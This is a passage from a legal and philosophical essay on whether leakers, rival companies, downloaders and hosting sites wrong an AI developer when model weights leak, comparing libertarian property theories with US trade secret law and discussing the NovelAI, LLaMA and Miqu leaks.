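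At this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling does not establish what happened inside OpenAI. The ruling does fit Kinsella's argument. If a thief later takes a job with a rival, that alone does not make the rival an accomplice.

Tishler thinks xAI would also have struggled to prove OpenAI used its code, because even the people who build these models cannot fully explain how they work. In an earlier case about self-driving cars, an expert persuaded the court that a new company could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks after an employee left the plaintiff. Copied weights would be easier to detect than copied code. If a rival ran the file unchanged, its model would assign nearly identical probabilities to each next piece of text as the developer's model, so the developer might recognize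 its model from the answers. Further training would make the copy harder to recognize.

### From an open request to an anonymous parcel

Rothbard's chapter on bribery would excuse the rival however it got the weights, but on the other views, whether the rival shares the wrong depends on how it got them. The table assumes that the engineer's leak violates the developer's rights and that the rival knows whose weights they are.

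| What the rival does | Kinsella | Dominiak and Block | Inducing a breach | US trade secret law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the engineer money for the weights | Accomplice | Accomplice | Liable | Liable |
| Buys weights that the engineer offers to sell | Probably an accomplice | Accomplice | Probably liable | Liable |
| Lets a new employee use weights they brought unasked | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Liable |
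| Runs weights from an anonymous parcel | Not an accomplice | Not an accomplice | Not liable | Liable |

Kinsella should treat the rival as an accomplice even if the engineer makes the first approach and so the rival has not "actively solicited" anything in the ordinary sense. The engineer still hands over the weights only because the rival agrees to pay, and a getaway driver is no less guilty if the robbers suggested the job.

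The new employee is harder to classify. If the weights are still on the employee's laptop when a manager learns of them, the employee has not yet disclosed them to the company, and a manager who provides chips to run them is helping with the disclosure. If the employee has already loaded them onto the company's servers without telling anyone, the manager can no longer help with the disclosure but can still help the employee keep breaking the promise. In both cases the company shares the wrong once the manager knows and lets it continue.

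Companies might try to avoid complicity by keeping managers from learning what recruits bring with them. O'Neill and Block hold that an accessory has to know about the crime, so someone who unknowingly sells shoes to a murderer is innocent. But a manager who tells recruits to bring anything useful and deliberately never asks what they brought is much more like someone who suspects a crime and chooses to help than like the shoe seller.

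The rival that receives the anonymous parcel did nothing to bring about the leak. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), which Mondaq's *xAI v OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* cites, a California court held that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation. A rival that opens the parcel and reports its contents to the developer has therefore done nothing wrong on any of these views. If it runs the weights instead, federal law can make it liable because it knows where they came from. On Kinsella's account, it would have to return a stolen drive, as it would a stolen watch, but it could keep a copy of the weights. If it then asked the sender for the next version, it would be soliciting a leak.

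## Whether people who download leaked weights wrong the developer

Suppose the engineer posts the weights on a file-sharing site and a stranger downloads them, knowing they were leaked. The stranger made no promise to the developer, did not access its computers and did not ask anyone to leak anything. Kinsella thinks such a person may run the model freely. Rothbard also opposed patents, but he thought an inventor could reserve the right to copy an invention, and that this would bind even strangers.

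### Rothbard's reserved rights

In his chapter on knowledge, which the Mises Institute hosts, Rothbard made one exception to his rule that people may repeat whatever they know. In his example, Brown lets Green into his house and shows him a secret invention on condition that Green keeps it to himself. Rothbard thought Brown had given Green only "conditional ownership" of the knowledge and had kept the right to spread it. If Green tells anyone, he uses Brown's right and is to that extent a thief.

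The engineer is in Green's position. Under title-transfer theory, the engineer's promise of secrecy entitles the developer at most to collect a bond. Reserved rights would give the developer a stronger claim, because it let the engineer handle the weights but kept the right to publish them. Publishing them would then be theft, whether or not the agreement names a sum.

Rothbard used a mousetrap to extend the argument to strangers. Brown sells mousetraps stamped "copyright Mr. Brown", and each buyer gets every right over the trap except the right to sell it or a copy of it. Green buys one, and Black, who has never dealt with Brown, sees it, then makes and sells replicas. Rothbard argued that Black violates Brown's property rights too, because nobody can acquire more rights over a thing than its previous owner had to give. Green never had the right to sell copies, so Black cannot have got it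 from him. Rothbard did not require Black to have noticed the stamp.

Black copies a product on public sale, and Rothbard did not discuss someone who hears about the secret invention from Green. But his reasoning still applies. The engineer had no right to publish the weights, so neither the downloader nor anyone who got them from the downloader acquired a right to run them. The result is the same if the weights came from an intruder, who had no rights in the file to pass on. Brown's reservation also never expires, so this private copyright would outlast any patent.

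The theory fits badly with the rest of the chapter. Rothbard had just denied that anyone can own the knowledge in another person's head, yet he limited Black's ownership of the ideas in Black's own head. He also defended journalists who refuse to name their sources, arguing that anyone may stay silent. But if the source is an employee who promised to keep the company's secrets, the argument about Black implies that the employee had no right to tell the newspaper, so the newspaper had no right to print the story. The reporter could lawfully protect the source and still be a thief for publishing. Few libertarians would welcome that result, and Rothbard did not explain how to avoid it.

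### Proving that a copy is a copy

Rothbard saw a practical difficulty in that Brown would have to prove that Black had access to his mousetrap and had not invented the same thing independently. He expected this to be easier to prove for books and paintings than for mousetraps.

Independent creation is even easier to rule out with weights. Even if only 100 of the model's trillion weights could vary between training runs, and each had just two equally likely values, the chance of a second developer matching all 100 would be 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about one in a million trillion trillion. The real chance is far smaller, so a downloader who has the file cannot credibly claim to have trained it.

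One good reason to dislike reserved rights is that a rule against copying mousetraps threatens honest inventors who have the same idea as Brown and cannot prove when they had it. This reason does not apply to model weights, because a rule against copying them threatens only people who have a copy.

But the evidence shows only that the downloader copied, which Kinsella can accept. A video might prove that I learned a dance by watching you without showing that I needed your permission to dance it.

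### The two books on the bench

Kinsella replies to Rothbard with a story about two copies of a novel. The author sells one without conditions and sells the other while reserving the right to copy it. Both buyers leave their books on a park bench, where a stranger finds them. The books look identical, yet on Rothbard's theory the stranger may copy one but not the other. Kinsella thinks this defeats the purpose of property, which is to help people avoid conflict, because people can respect only the boundaries they can see.

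A downloader can be in the same position as the stranger. Sites that host open-weight models carry an enormous number of files, and a leaked one under an innocent name looks like the rest. When newspapers have reported the leak of a famous model, though, a downloader who sees its name on the file knows where the boundary is supposed to be. The developer could even publish a hash of the secret file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone could then check a suspicious download against the hash, which would reveal nothing useful about the weights themselves. (The check would catch only exact copies, because rounding or retraining the weights changes the hash.)

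Kinsella's objection also proves too much, because it would apply to physical goods as well, and he does not apply it there. In his notes to *Nobody Owns Bitcoin*, he says that someone who innocently buys a stolen watch must give it back once the owner comes forward. A stolen watch looks just like an honest one of the same make. If a watch's history can limit what its buyer may do with it even though nobody can see that history, then it is not absurd for a book's unseen history to do the same. Kinsella can answer that the watch is scarce and the text of the novel is not. That may be right, but then his argument depends on scarcity, and the example of the two books adds little to what he had already argued.

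Kinsella also quotes Palmer's question of whether an author could lend you a book while reserving the right to remember it, and then sue you for recalling the hero's name. Palmer is suggesting that owners cannot reserve whatever right they like just by announcing it. A defender of Rothbard might say that readers cannot help remembering, whereas a downloader can easily refrain from copying a file. This difference makes a ban on copying weights much less oppressive than a ban on remembering, but it doesn't explain how the author or the developer acquired a right over what other people keep in their own brains or on their own drives.

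### Whether the downloader needs permission

Kinsella's best reply is that Black already has the right to build a mousetrap, because he owns the wood and wire, and so does not get it from Green. Kinsella compares him to a man who prances around naked on his own hundred acres. The man does not need to find a right to do so in his deeds, because the land is his and he is not invading anyone else's. If Black never needed anything from Green, it does not matter that Green had nothing to give.

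Rothbard's rule about title works well for the mousetrap that Brown made. If Green had only rented it, he could not have sold it to Black. But the rule doesn't cover a second mousetrap made from Black's materials, unless Brown already owned the design. Rothbard cannot assume that Brown owned it, because he and Kinsella disagree about whether anyone can own a design.

Reserved-rights theory therefore cannot bind the downloader unless it is combined with a theory of ownership, such as Kelley's view that people own what they create. But if the developer owns the weights, it hardly needs to reserve any rights, just as a car owner does not need to post a notice forbidding theft. Without a theory of ownership, the developer kept only control over its own machines and a claim on the engineer when it let the engineer handle the weights, and the downloader interferes with neither.

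Kinsella takes the objection further with the example of a person who never sees the book but learns its plot from gossip or graffiti. Someone who reads a published analysis of the leaked weights, or sends a few questions to a copy running on a stranger's server, is in a similar position. Rothbard considers Black bound even though Black only saw the mousetrap, so it is hard to see how Rothbard could excuse these people. A theory that gave the developer a right over the file alone would be more plausible, but it would no longer be a theory about knowledge that people hold on conditions.

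### Stolen watches and stolen files

In the oil story, Kinsella contrasts the neighbours' knowledge with a stolen watch. The watch still has an owner, wherever it is, and an innocent buyer who returns it can seek the price back from the thief. Kinsella holds that a secret has no owner, so there is no one to return it to.

The developer already has its weights, so all the downloader can do is delete a copy. How much that helps the developer depends on how many other people have copies. Deleting the only leaked copy restores the secret, but if 10,000 people have copies, one deletion leaves 9,999.

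Deleting a file is usually less of a sacrifice than returning a stolen watch bought in good faith. The watch's buyer may have paid thousands of dollars, while a downloader typically paid nothing and loses only something they did not have before. So if we are willing to take the watch from its buyer, we can hardly object that making the downloader delete the weights is too harsh. A company that had built its business on the file in good faith would have a better complaint. But unlike the watch's owner, the developer lacks a right that existed before anyone asked for anything back.

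For the same reason, publicity about a leak helps the developer less than it might seem to. A buyer who learns that a watch is stolen and keeps it does wrong because the watch had an owner all along. But if a musician announced that nobody else could whistle a certain tune, people who heard the announcement would be just as free to whistle it as people who missed it, because announcing a claim does not make it valid. News of a leak resolves Kinsella's complaint about invisible boundaries, but it does not give the developer a right if it had none before.

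### What American law expects of recipients

American law falls between Rothbard and Kinsella. It holds downloaders liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had used improper means. It therefore treats an innocent downloader more gently than the innocent buyer of a stolen watch, and a knowing downloader more harshly than Kinsella would. Secrets can also cease to exist under American law. Samuelson (2003) explains in *Resolving Conflicts Between Trade Secrets and the First Amendment* that people who did not themselves misappropriate a secret are not liable if it had already become public through no fault of theirs.

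In one of her examples, the *Washington Post* obtained texts that the Church of Scientology claimed as trade secrets. The newspaper knew about the claim, but the texts had been in open court records and on the internet for ten days. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a federal judge held that they were no longer secret. The judge wrote that the person who first posted a secret might be liable, but someone who merely downloads it is not.

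Hearing an accusation is also different from knowing that it is true. Samuelson cites a 1992 Delaware case in which a company had heard about a lawsuit against an alleged misappropriator. The court would not infer from this that the company knew of any misappropriation, and refused a preliminary order against the company. A rumour that a model has leaked may therefore be weaker evidence that a downloader knew of the leak than a statement from the developer confirming it.

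The best-known dispute over a secret that strangers spread online is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. The association licensed CSS, the system that encrypted films on DVD. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, posted DeCSS, a program that bypassed it. The association said that DeCSS contained secrets Johansen had learned by reverse-engineering a DVD player's software, in breach of a licence he had clicked to accept. It sued Andrew Bunner and 520 other people who had posted the program or linked to it. It alleged that they should have known where the program came from, but not that any of them had taken the secrets themselves. By the time it sued, DeCSS had been on hundreds of sites for at least two months.

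Judge Elving ordered the defendants to remove DeCSS. He worried that thieves would otherwise escape liability by posting whatever they stole on the internet. A California appeals court reversed the order in 2001, holding that the program's source code was speech. The state's supreme court then held that such an order could be compatible with free speech if trade secret law justified it, and sent the case back. In 2004 the appeals court decided that trade secret law did not justify the order, because DeCSS had spread so widely before the hearing that there was probably no secret left to protect.

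Elving's worry was reasonable, but it was about the wrong people. A thief who posts a secret remains liable for doing so and cannot use the posting as a defence, whereas later recipients escape liability.

Under this rule, someone who downloads leaked weights an hour after the engineer posts them, knowing what they are, may be liable, while someone who does so a year later with the same knowledge probably is not. This difference makes more sense if the developer's right is only that people not destroy the weights' secrecy by improper means, because by the ten-thousandth download there is no secrecy left to destroy. It would make no sense if downloading the weights were like walking across the developer's land, since the ten-thousandth person to cross a field is trespassing as much as the first. So American law does not go as far as Rothbard did, even though American courts often call trade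 secrets property.

People who download or repost the weights might also appeal to free speech. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast a phone call between two officials of a teachers' union, which an unknown person had illegally recorded. The host had reason to know the recording was illegal but played no part in making it. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the broadcast because the call dealt with a matter of public concern. The Court left open whether that protection extends to disclosing trade secrets, which it gave as an example of private matters.

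A newspaper that printed a developer's hidden safety tests would have a good claim to be like the radio host, and somebody who reposted the weights would have a weaker one. Samuelson distinguishes secrets that consist of information from secrets that are things, such as the moulds a factory uses to cast its products, and notes that orders about things seldom raise free speech questions. Weights are information, but people use them much as a factory uses a mould. Almost nobody downloads weights to read them, whereas programmers could learn how DeCSS worked by reading its source code.

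### NovelAI

In the earliest of the well-known leaks, copies of NovelAI's image generator spread online after a breach at its developer, Anlatan, in October 2022. There is no sign that the people who downloaded them had promised Anlatan anything.

Anlatan targeted people who helped others get the files. A discussion on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces two notices that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November. In them, Anlatan complained about notebooks (web documents that can run code on Google's computers) that were distributing leaked "checkpoint" files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Later that month, Anlatan sent GitHub a notice about a user whose page linked to the leaked software and included some of the company's server code. In that notice, Anlatan listed 23 copies of the page that other users had made and said it had caught the same user once before.

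On the contract-only account, that user wronged nobody by linking to the files if he had no part in the break-in. On Rothbard's account, he and the owners of all 23 copies infringed Anlatan's rights. Under American law, much depends on whether the model was still secret by late November. It probably was not after several weeks of public sharing, which may be one reason Anlatan relied on copyright.

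### LLaMA

The usual account is that Meta's LLaMA leaked through people Meta had given access to. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the model on 24 February 2023 to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later, a link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so a typical downloader also passes pieces on to others.

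Whoever leaked the model after accepting Meta's terms probably broke them, but the people on 4chan had not accepted any terms. The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) later wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the release had "seemingly minimal protections" and that Meta should have known the model would spread. The senators asked how many researchers had received the weights and how Meta had vetted them. If the senators were right, Meta may not have taken the reasonable precautions that trade secret law requires. In that case, LLaMA was never a trade secret, and even a downloader who knew about the leak was not liable under that law.

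In its takedown notice of 20 March, Meta (2023) did not mention trade secrets. It described itself as the owner of the copyright "and/or" of exclusive rights in LLaMA, without explaining which. The notice named the GitHub repository llama-dl, but GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories because Meta's agent said they had reviewed a representative number of the copies and that most or all of the copies infringed Meta's rights.

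The maker of llama-dl, shawwn (2023), disputed part of the story, telling The Verge that he had downloaded the weights from Facebook and not from 4chan. If so, he accessed Meta's own servers, and under the contract-only account, whether he wronged Meta would depend on whether it had permitted that access.

The senators mention other people who had the model write their Tinder profiles and chat with their matches. Meta soon changed its own policy and in July 2023 published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for general use under a licence.

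### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that the model beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. It used the same prompt format as the French company Mistral's models, and users guessed that its name stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means rounding its weights to make the file smaller.

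A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat. The file was a watermarked version, with its weights rounded to lower precision, of an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2.

Before Mensch's statement, people who downloaded the model had some excuse for not knowing that anyone had done wrong. Mistral was known for releasing models without announcing them, and some users suspected that it had leaked this one on purpose. People who downloaded it after the statement no longer had that excuse, but many already had the file by then.

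The leaker's position is also unclear, because Mensch did not say what the employee had signed. If only the customer had a contract with Mistral, then on the contract-only account the employee broke a duty to the customer, and Mistral's complaint was against the customer. Mistral would have had no contractual claim against the person who leaked its weights, let alone against those who downloaded them.

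Mensch edited miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page to add the comment "Might consider attribution", and Mistral did not demand the model's removal. The comment was as much a joke as a request, and it was hardly a licence. But people can waive their rights, as even Rothbard's Brown could by letting everyone copy his mousetrap. A developer that jokes on the leaker's page and doesn't ask for the file to be removed gives later downloaders good reason to think it does not much mind. Of the people who downloaded weights in these three leaks, those who took Miqu after Mensch's comment are the hardest to accuse of wronging the developer.

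Some users objected more strongly than Mistral did. In a discussion called *Ethical issue(s)*, one asked Hugging Face to remove the model out of respect for the company and to avoid setting a dangerous precedent. Others replied that they would upload it again if it was removed.

Some of the leaks since then have involved source code, not weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of the code behind its programming tool Claude Code, which the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) attributes to a packaging error. If a developer published weights in the same way, no thief or disloyal employee would be involved. Rothbard's argument that the source had no rights to pass on would fail, because the source would be the owner. Under American law, a downloader's liability would depend on whether they knew that the release was a mistake before they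 came to rely on the weights.

### Modified copies

People usually modify a leaked model. They may round its weights, fine-tune it (train it a little more on new examples) or merge it with another model. For example, the versions of Miqu on the leaker's page ranged from 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes, depending on how heavily the leaker rounded the weights. Another user converted the model back to a 16-bit format.

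In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram used that conversion to build a larger model from overlapping blocks of Miqu's layers. It stacks the bottom half of the original, then the middle half, then the top half. The result has 120 layers instead of 80, but all of them came from the leaked file. Hugging Face was still hosting the larger model in August 2026.

In Rothbard's example, Brown reserved the right to sell "an identical copy", and none of these models is identical to the one Mistral gave its customer. Brown could have reserved more, but if developers may reserve whatever they like, a developer could claim every model anyone derived from its weights, and perhaps every essay anyone wrote with the help of such a model. Downloaders would then be bound by an agreement they had never read.

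The theory needs a limit that does not depend on the developer's wording. One option is to cover any file that a person could make only by starting from the secret weights. This would include wolfram's model and an ordinary fine-tuned copy, whose weights are mostly close to the original's. It would exclude a model trained on the leaked model's answers, since a paying customer could have collected similar answers without the file. A merge of two developers' models would still be awkward, because if each weight is the average of one from each developer, both have an equal claim to the whole merge and neither can use it without the other's consent.

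A developer also takes a risk by insisting that nobody can pass on more rights than they received. Mistral built Miqu from Llama 2, so on Rothbard's theory its own rights were subject to whatever Meta had reserved. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Llama 2's licence forbade using the model to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Miqu was a derivative, so it may well have complied. But the same rule applies to the documents on which Meta trained Llama 2. If their authors reserved the right to copy them, and training involves copying, the developers would be in Black's position before any downloader was.

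wolfram makes a related point in the model's defence, arguing that AI built on everybody's knowledge should be free to everybody. A commenter in the thread about NovelAI similarly asked whether Anlatan had not stolen artists' work to train its model. This is a fair challenge to a developer that took other people's work without asking and then calls its own downloaders thieves. But it does not show that the downloaders did nothing wrong. If you take my bicycle, a stranger who takes it from you has not done me a favour. wolfram would say that the public as a whole created the material, so the downloader is no stranger to it. Even so, most of the authors might prefer payment, or a say in the matter, to free access to a model.

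wolfram's other argument is that a machine produced the weights, so they have no copyright owner who could restrict their use. Even if that is right, as Henderson and Lemley think it probably is, trade secret law may still restrict what people do with the files. wolfram would have done better to say that Miqu was no longer a secret.

### The sites that host the files

A site that hosts leaked weights did not leak them and usually does not run them. Under the contract-only account, the site is free to store any numbers on its own servers, even after the developer complains. Under Rothbard's theory, it violates the developer's rights each time it sends out a copy.

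Under American copyright law, an owner can notify a site of infringing material, and the site can avoid liability by promptly removing it. Trade secret law has no equivalent procedure, which helps to explain why Anlatan and Meta both sent copyright notices about models in which they may have had no copyright. The procedure favours removal, because ignoring a valid notice can lead to a lawsuit and obeying an invalid one carries little risk for the site. GitHub says that it contacted some or all of the users Anlatan named and gave them a chance to make changes before removal. Anyone among the 403 targeted by Meta who had removed the offending material from their copy may have had a real grievance.

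Legal notices can work even against people who think they are in the right. According to a Reddit post in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a project took down its modified versions of Llama after hearing from Meta's representatives, although Meta itself had published the original weights. Notices work less well when no single site controls the file. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open-weight models over BitTorrent and promises that nobody can ever take them down, and leaked weights could spread the same way.

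A site's terms may also forbid users to upload files they have no right to share. Someone who posts leaked weights there may then break a promise, even on the contract-only account. But the promise is to the site, so only the site can complain unless the terms also give the developer a claim.

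## Other reasons why taking or using secret weights might be wrong

The contract-only account implies that someone who downloads leaked weights at home wrongs nobody, and Rothbard could condemn the download only by assuming that the developer already owned the information. Most lawyers and philosophers who defend trade secrets rely on neither view. Some say that a secret is a limited kind of property, or that exploiting a stolen one is unfair. Others say that people may decide what to disclose, or that nobody should profit from another person's wrong. Any of these reasons could apply even to someone who made no promise.

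### Secrets as property

In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered health, safety and environmental data that a chemical company had given to a federal agency. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. The Court held that this rule protected the data to the extent that Missouri law recognised a property right in them as trade secrets. Richard Epstein's *The Constitutional Protection of Trade Secrets under the Takings Clause* (2004) defends this kind of protection. If even the government has to pay for a secret it takes, one might think that an intruder or a downloader cannot just take one.

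But the Court relied on Missouri law to establish that the secrets were property, so its decision cannot show that Missouri was right. American courts also count contractual rights as property under the same clause, although a contractual right binds only the other party. Calling a secret property therefore doesn't settle whether a stranger has to respect it. Michael Risch's *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?* concludes that one has to examine the particular rights a secret's holder has and ask what justifies them. Calling secrets property can also do harm. According to *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, many of the disclosures that regulators now require about commercial products would have been impossible if earlier courts had treated secrets as property in this way.

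In older cases, courts used the word "property" in a weaker sense. *Trade Secrets, Unjust Enrichment, and the Classification of Obligations* (Hill, 1999) describes *Peabody v. Norfolk* (1868) as the first major American case on trade secrets. The Massachusetts court said that someone who invents a secret process "has a property in it", but has no exclusive right against the public or against people who learn it in good faith. The inventor could stop only someone who used or revealed the process in breach of contract and confidence, which is hardly more protection than the contract-only account allows.

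In *Intellectual Usufructs*, Claeys (2011) tries to explain how such a limited right can still be property. He argues that rights in a river are a better comparison than ownership of land. The owner of a riverside mill may use the current to turn the wheel without owning the water, and the neighbours may use the river too. Lawyers call this kind of right a usufruct. A developer with a usufruct in its weights could object if somebody interfered with its use of them, but not if a competitor trained an equally good model.

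The comparison has an obvious weakness. A neighbour who diverts the river leaves the mill with less water, whereas a firm whose secret gets out loses only its exclusivity, as Robison points out in *The Confidence Game*.

Claeys could reply that the law protects the holder's use of the secret to compete. *Use at Common Law and Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (Claeys 2010) explains that a holder once had to prove that it was continuously using the secret to make its products more competitive. A copy of the weights can interfere with that use as badly as an upstream dam interferes with a mill, but so can an honest rival's model. To condemn only the copier, Claeys needs a further rule about how people may obtain information, and that rule would have to explain most of what is wrong with the copying.

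If he can supply one, the intruder who sells access to the model and the downloader who sets up a competing service both wrong the developer. Someone who runs the leaked model to write birthday poems is more like a child paddling below the mill. The older rule about use is also awkward because a developer that trained a model, judged it too dangerous to run and locked it away would have had no trade secret in the file it most wanted to protect. Modern statutes avoid this by protecting information that has only potential value.

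### Fair dealing

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought property was the wrong starting point for the argument. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *E. I. du Pont de Nemours Powder Company v. Masland* (1917), du Pont wanted to stop a former employee, Walter Masland, from using or revealing its secret processes. Masland, who planned to make artificial leather, said that many of the supposed secrets were well known in the trade, and he wanted to show them to expert witnesses to help prove it.

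Holmes reasoned that Masland had learned du Pont's processes in confidence, whether or not the secrets were valuable property. "The property may be denied but the confidence cannot be," he wrote. Masland therefore could not show the processes to experts while the two sides gathered evidence, even for his own defense, unless the trial judge decided that he needed to.

This reasoning explains why an engineer who signed nothing may still have a duty to keep the developer's secrets. It does not apply to the intruder or the downloader, because neither accepted a confidence. Kinsella could agree with Holmes that the duty comes from the relationship between the parties and conclude that strangers don't have it.

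Good faith between people who trust each other does not cover strangers, so lawyers had to widen it into fair dealing among competitors. In 1939 the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, described the protection as being against "breach of faith and reprehensible means of learning another's secret". Lemley notes that the Restatement firmly denied that secrets were property and based liability on competing in bad faith.

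Reichman (2011), in *How trade secrecy law generates a natural semicommons of innovative know-how*, argues that the law entitles an innovator only to *lead time*, the head start it enjoys while others work out its methods honestly. Society gains when they do, as when the price of a ballpoint pen fell from $70 in jewellers' shops to 7 cents. A competitor that steals the secret skips this work, unfairly destroys the innovator's lead time, and should pay for the loss.

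Nobody can work out a model's exact weights from its answers, so the natural measure of the developer's claim is the time an honest rival would need to train an equally good model. Suppose a leak costs the developer $50 million a month in lost income for 20 months, but honest rivals would have caught up after six months. On this measure, the developer has a claim to $300 million of the $1 billion it lost.

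Fair dealing is a problematic standard because people disagree about what is fair, and judges can condemn whatever strikes them as underhand, as in the case of the photographers who flew over du Pont's plant. Even where the unfairness is plain, it may not wrong the developer in particular. A company that runs leaked weights avoids training costs that every honest competitor had to pay. If this is unfair, it is unfair to all those competitors, including the ones whose weights nobody took.

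An intruder who steals weights in order to compete therefore violates fair dealing, as does a company that knowingly builds a business on them. The principle hardly applies to a hobbyist, who is not competing with anyone.

### The right to keep ideas to oneself

The American philosopher Edwin Hettinger argued in 1989 that people who want to restrict the use of ideas have to justify doing so, because many people can use the same idea at once. He thought incentives could justify some restrictions, but he was especially doubtful about trade secrets. He argued that they keep ideas hidden, can stifle competition, and can make it harder for employees to change jobs. He suggested getting rid of most of them and relying more on patents.

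The business ethicist Lynn Sharp Paine replied that Hettinger treats ideas like natural resources to be divided up, when in fact they start with the people who have them. A person may keep an idea private, tell a few friends or publish it, and other people have no general right to hear it. Forcing people to reveal their thoughts would invade their privacy and probably change what they thought. So in Paine's view, the person demanding access has to justify it.

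She argues that people keep this right when they write in a diary or confide in a friend, and even when somebody tricks them or steals their papers. She also expects third parties to respect a confidence they discover, even by accident. This applies to the downloader more directly than Holmes's argument does. If a thief posts a diary online, each stranger who reads it knowing what it is seems to wrong the diarist, the ten-thousandth as much as the first.

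Weights are not much like a diary, though. The trillion numbers don't express the thoughts of anyone at the developer, and publishing them doesn't reveal anyone's inner life. The developer is also a company. Paine recognizes this difficulty and asks whether it matters if the holder of a secret has two members or 100,000 employees. Her answer depends on trust. She imagines three entrepreneurs who show their cookie recipe to a possible investor, who then sells it to a multinational food company. Without some protection, she argues, small firms could not safely seek money, and employers would hire relatives and friends because they could not trust strangers.

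The cookie example gives a good reason to hold the investor to the confidence, and perhaps the multinational that bought the recipe, but a weaker reason to restrain people who find the recipe on the internet a year later. Paine would say that a remedy against them makes it safer to confide in people. That is true, but it is an argument from the good effects of a rule rather than from respect for anybody's private thoughts. On her view, then, the intruder clearly wrongs the developer by forcing a disclosure, and the downloader probably wrongs the developer too while the weights are still largely secret. Unlike the case against the diary's readers, the case against the downloader gets weaker as the file spreads.

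Paine accepts that a seller must tell buyers about hidden defects and safety risks, so a developer could not use the right she describes to conceal from its customers that a model was dangerous. Fishman and Varadarajan (2024) note that companies do claim secrecy over embarrassing facts, such as workplace injury statistics, employee diversity data and consumer complaints, and object that courts rarely ask what a company did to earn protection for such information. Weights would easily pass that test, unlike a file of complaints that the company wishes it had never received.

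### Profiting from somebody else's wrong

Hill defends trade secret law on the ground of *unjust enrichment*, the principle that someone who gains unjustly at another's expense should give up the gain. He tries to infer what the law values from how much it makes people pay.

Suppose a downloader sells access to leaked weights in a country the developer does not serve. Customers pay $12 million, chips and staff cost $8 million, and a licence from the developer would have cost $1 million. A court could choose among five measures, which Hill takes from the legal scholar Hanoch Dagan.

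| What the downloader has to pay | Amount | What the measure protects, according to Hill |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's loss | Nothing | The downloader's claim to share what the developer has |
| The price of a licence | $1 million | The developer's wellbeing |
| A share of the profit, allowing for the downloader's own contribution | Between $1 million and $4 million | The developer's wellbeing, and a bargain it might have struck |
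| All the profit | $4 million | The developer's control over the weights |
| All the income | $12 million | The developer's control, with condemnation of the downloader |

Hill reads the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute that most American states have adopted, as giving the holder the greater of the licence price and the share of the profit. He infers that the law protects people's security in their wealth and that it treats a secret, to a small degree, as part of its owner's identity. Dagan himself disagrees. He thinks a trade secret has less to do with its holder's identity than other intellectual property does, and that the holder can insist only that others use proper means to get it.

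Hill's method can show what lawmakers seem to have cared about, but not whether they were right to. It also doesn't explain what makes an enrichment "unjust". People can profit from a wrong without owing its victims anything, as a glazier does when he replaces shop windows broken in a riot. Claeys (2011) argues in *Private Law Theory and Corrective Justice in Trade Secrecy* that unjust enrichment, like tort and contract, only corrects violations of rights that come from somewhere else. Anyone who thinks the downloader should hand over the profit therefore has to show first that the developer had a right to what produced it.

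The best precedent for skipping this step is *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). International News Service had copied Associated Press stories from bulletin boards and early editions of newspapers, where anyone could read them. The Supreme Court ordered it to stop, on the grounds that it was trying to reap where it had not sown. Holmes objected that a thing does not become property merely because people will pay for it. He was right to worry, because nearly every business benefits from work that others have done. The second restaurant on a street, for example, benefits from the customers that the first one attracted.

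The intruder profits from their own wrong, so in their case the principle adds little to the claim for gains made by trespassing. Most downloaders make no money. One who would otherwise have paid $20 a month for the developer's service saves $240 a year, less the cost of electricity, and one who would never have subscribed gains something while the developer loses nothing. The downloader with the $4 million profit is the hardest to defend, but even if he does not deserve the money, that does not show that the developer deserves it.

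### Bone's doubts

Robert Bone, an American legal scholar, thinks none of these theories works. He argued in 1998 that trade secret law has no justification of its own once it goes beyond contract, as the Written Description post *The Trade Secret-Contract Interface* (2018) explains. Courts fill the "normative vacuum", he wrote, by treating the law as a licence to police commercial morality.

Bone argues largely by elimination. Breaking into a building is already trespass, lying to get a secret is already fraud, and an employee who reveals one has usually broken a contract. Someone who has done none of these things has only acquired information without its holder's consent. In a passage that Hill quotes, Bone denies that there is a "convincing reason to impose liability" on this person merely because they took information, or because it was secret. He would leave most of the protection of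 secrets to contract.

In *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law*, Bone (2014) replies to later defenders of the law. He accepts that broad protection could be desirable if it did society more good than harm, but says nobody has the evidence to tell whether it does. He argues that patents already encourage much invention and that companies have their own reasons to collect commercial information. He doubts that the law spreads knowledge, because a business partner who learns a secret under a confidentiality agreement cannot pass it on. He is also unpersuaded by the argument that the law saves companies money on guarding their secrets.

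Bone and Kinsella would reach much the same conclusions about weights. Both would hold the engineer to an agreement and apply ordinary trespass law to the intruder, and neither finds a good reason to restrain the downloader. That should lend these conclusions some support, because Bone does not share Kinsella's premise that property exists only to settle conflicts over scarce things. Bone also does not rely on Kinsella's title-transfer theory, so he can let a court order the engineer to keep quiet.

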